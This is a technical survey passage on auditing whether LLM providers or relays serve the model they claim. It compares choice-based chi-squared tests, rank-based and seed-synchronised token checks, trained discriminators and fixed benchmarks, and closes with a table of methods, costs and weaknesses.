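A relay resells access to other companies' models, so its customers may want to know whether they are getting the model they paid for. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask the relay to choose from short lists of options, such as numbers, letters or colours. Different models favour different options even when told to choose at random. The auditor sends each of five prompts 50 times and compares the answers with 1,000 stored answers per prompt from a trusted endpoint.

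For each prompt, a chi-squared test compares the count of each option with the count expected if both endpoints had the same distribution. The same test would work for the support assistant if its operator already knew to count answers, questions and refusals. If 1,000 replies from each period contained exactly the expected shares of these categories, the chi-squared statistic would be 31.1 and the p-value about 2 × 10⁻⁷. A trained discriminator's AUC gives a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻⁸ for the same replies, but the discriminator must first be trained on other replies. Counting is usually the better choice when the right categories are known.

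Miao and colleagues combine the p-values of the five prompts as follows:

T = average of tan(π(½ − p)), and combined p-value = ½ − arctan(T)/π.

A very small p-value makes its term very large, so one informative prompt can determine the result. If one prompt gives a p-value of 0.0001 and the other four give 0.5, the combined p-value is about 0.0005. This matters when a relay recognises some of the test prompts and sends them to the genuine model.

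The researchers tested every ordered pair of 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. For the four advertised models they analysed in detail, more than 99.5% of decisions were correct on average. A relay serving the right model counts for only 1/16 of that average, so the false-alarm rate could be as high as 8%. The substitutes also didn't include quantized versions of the advertised model, which would probably be harder to detect. For these four models, collecting the reference answers cost $0.06 to $0.96, and each audit of 250 requests then cost $0.003 to $0.048.

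Changing the settings can cause a rejection even when the model is the right one. With moderate changes, such as instructions to answer in lower case or in JSON, DeepSeek Flash passed at most 1% of audits. With minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69%. This sensitivity is useful to an operator who wants to know about any change, but a customer needs to rule out different settings before accusing a relay of fraud.

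If the auditor has reference answers from the likely substitutes, the same counts can help identify which one is in use and estimate its share of the traffic. The method chooses the model and share that make the observed answers most probable. In simulations with a half-and-half mixture, the typical error in the estimated share was 6 percentage points with 50 answers per prompt and 3 with 200. The simulations drew on stored answers, so they do not include the complications of a live service.

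### Checks against a trusted copy

An auditor with the model's weights can calculate how probable each token should have been. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a rank-based uniformity test by Zhu and colleagues that uses these probabilities. For each prompt, the auditor takes one reply from the API and typically 100 from a local copy. The test scores each reply by how highly the local copy ranks its tokens, then records where the API's reply falls among the local ones. If the two systems have the same distribution, every position is equally likely, so API replies that fall near one end too often indicate a difference between the systems.

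This test was designed to catch quantized substitutes and needs no cooperation from the provider. It needs the reference model's weights, so a customer could use it for Llama but not for GPT-6. Generating the 100 local replies per prompt also takes computing power, but incurs no API fees.

Karvonen and colleagues' own method removes most of the randomness instead of averaging over it. Many systems choose a token by adding random noise to every logit and taking the largest total:

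chosen token = the i with the largest ℓᵢ + T gᵢ,

where ℓᵢ is the logit of token i, T is the temperature, and gᵢ is random noise generated from a seed. If the provider uses a known seed, a verifier with a trusted copy can generate the same noise and predict the next token. The score for each token is the verifier's largest total minus its total for the token that the provider returned. It is zero when they agree.

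Suppose the verifier's totals are 5.20 for "refund" and 5.19 for "return", and the provider chose "return". The score is only 0.01, which rounding could explain. If the total for "return" were 3.00, the score would be 2.20, which is much harder to explain by rounding. The verifier limits very large scores, averages them over many tokens, and compares the result with scores from deployments known to be acceptable.

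In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly when the provider and verifier followed the same specification. The check detected 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens, about the length of one long reply. For Llama 3.1 8B, it also detected a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 within a few thousand tokens, even when the two sides used different kinds of processor. The same change was harder to detect for a larger Qwen model, because its scores varied more between processors.

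The verifier can process a finished reply several times faster than a model can write one, because it reads all the tokens in parallel. If the provider doesn't reveal its seeds, the verifier can still check replies generated at temperature zero, which involve no random noise, but this would miss faults in the random sampling. A company monitoring its own servers can control the seeds, so the check is well suited to finding faults there, such as the compiler bug that disrupted Claude's choice of tokens in 2025.

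### Direct comparisons with a trained discriminator

In *Failing Loudly* (2018), Rabanser and colleagues compared discriminators with other shift detectors on images given to a classifier, rather than on the outputs of a generative model. The discriminator did worse than the best method, which passed the images through a classifier already trained on the original task and then tested whether the distribution of its outputs had changed.

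That ranking does not necessarily apply to generative outputs. An image classifier's outputs are a short summary designed for its task, but no standard summary captures everything that matters in a written reply. Rabanser and colleagues also could not choose the incoming images, whereas the operator of a language model can repeat prompts, choose especially sensitive ones, and sometimes obtain token probabilities. The closest equivalent of Rabanser and colleagues' best method would be to test several behaviour scores, which works well only if the scores cover what changed.

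None of the six papers in this section compares a trained discriminator with another test on the same language model outputs. Gao and colleagues tried several kernels and counting tests but no trained classifier. Cai and colleagues, who come closest, fine-tuned four pretrained text models to distinguish the replies of four language models from those of their 8-bit versions, using 10,000 training replies and 1,000 validation replies from each version. Accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%. With 2,000 validation replies per comparison, the standard error is about 1.1 percentage points, so all these results are consistent with guessing, but also with a true accuracy of 51%, which 2,000 replies are too few to detect reliably.

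However, the classifiers were tested on chat replies generated at a temperature of 0.6, and the MMD tests on short continuations of Wikipedia extracts generated at a temperature of 1, so the results don't establish which method is better. The million completions that Gao and colleagues released would be a good basis for a fair comparison, provided the discriminator's training examples counted towards the number of samples it used.

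### Fixed benchmarks and the choice of method

A fixed benchmark is the most direct test of whether a particular ability has declined, but it is often a poor way to detect that a model has changed. Cai and colleagues found that the 8-bit version of Llama 3 70B scored 77.8% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, compared with 78.2% for the original. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it scored 33.2%, above the original's 29.6%. Frequent benchmarking can also be expensive. Chauvin and colleagues mention a project that tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

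A dishonest provider can evade any test with fixed, recognisable prompts, such as well-known questions or the letter "x", by sending those prompts to the genuine model. A discriminator trained on ordinary traffic is harder to evade this way, because the provider would have to treat all traffic as a possible test. For routine monitoring, the operator can run a test that uses few resources every day, and train a discriminator only after an alarm to help find out what changed. The operator still has to control false alarms over time, for example with a betting test.

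| Situation | Method | Outputs needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown changes in ordinary traffic | Trained discriminator | Often thousands of replies | Changes in the requests also raise alarms |
| The relevant kinds of reply are known | Chi-squared test on their counts | Often hundreds of replies | Misses changes within a category |
| Repeated prompts, text only | MMD with a string kernel | About 250 completions per system | Weak against some quantized models |
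| The API returns log probabilities | Log-probability tracking | 10 to 24 single tokens per sample | Few APIs return them |
| Frequent, cheap checks with text only | Border inputs | 15 single tokens per test | Hidden reasoning can prevent it |
| A relay may be serving another model | Simple choices | 250 short answers, plus 5,000 for reference | Different settings can look like a different model |
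| The weights are available, but not the seeds | Rank-based test | One API reply and about 100 local ones per prompt | Needs computing power for the local replies |
| The weights and seeds are available | Seed-synchronised check | Hundreds to thousands of tokens | Needs the provider's cooperation on seeds |
| A particular ability may have declined | Fixed benchmark | Usually hundreds of graded answers | Misses changes in anything it doesn't test |
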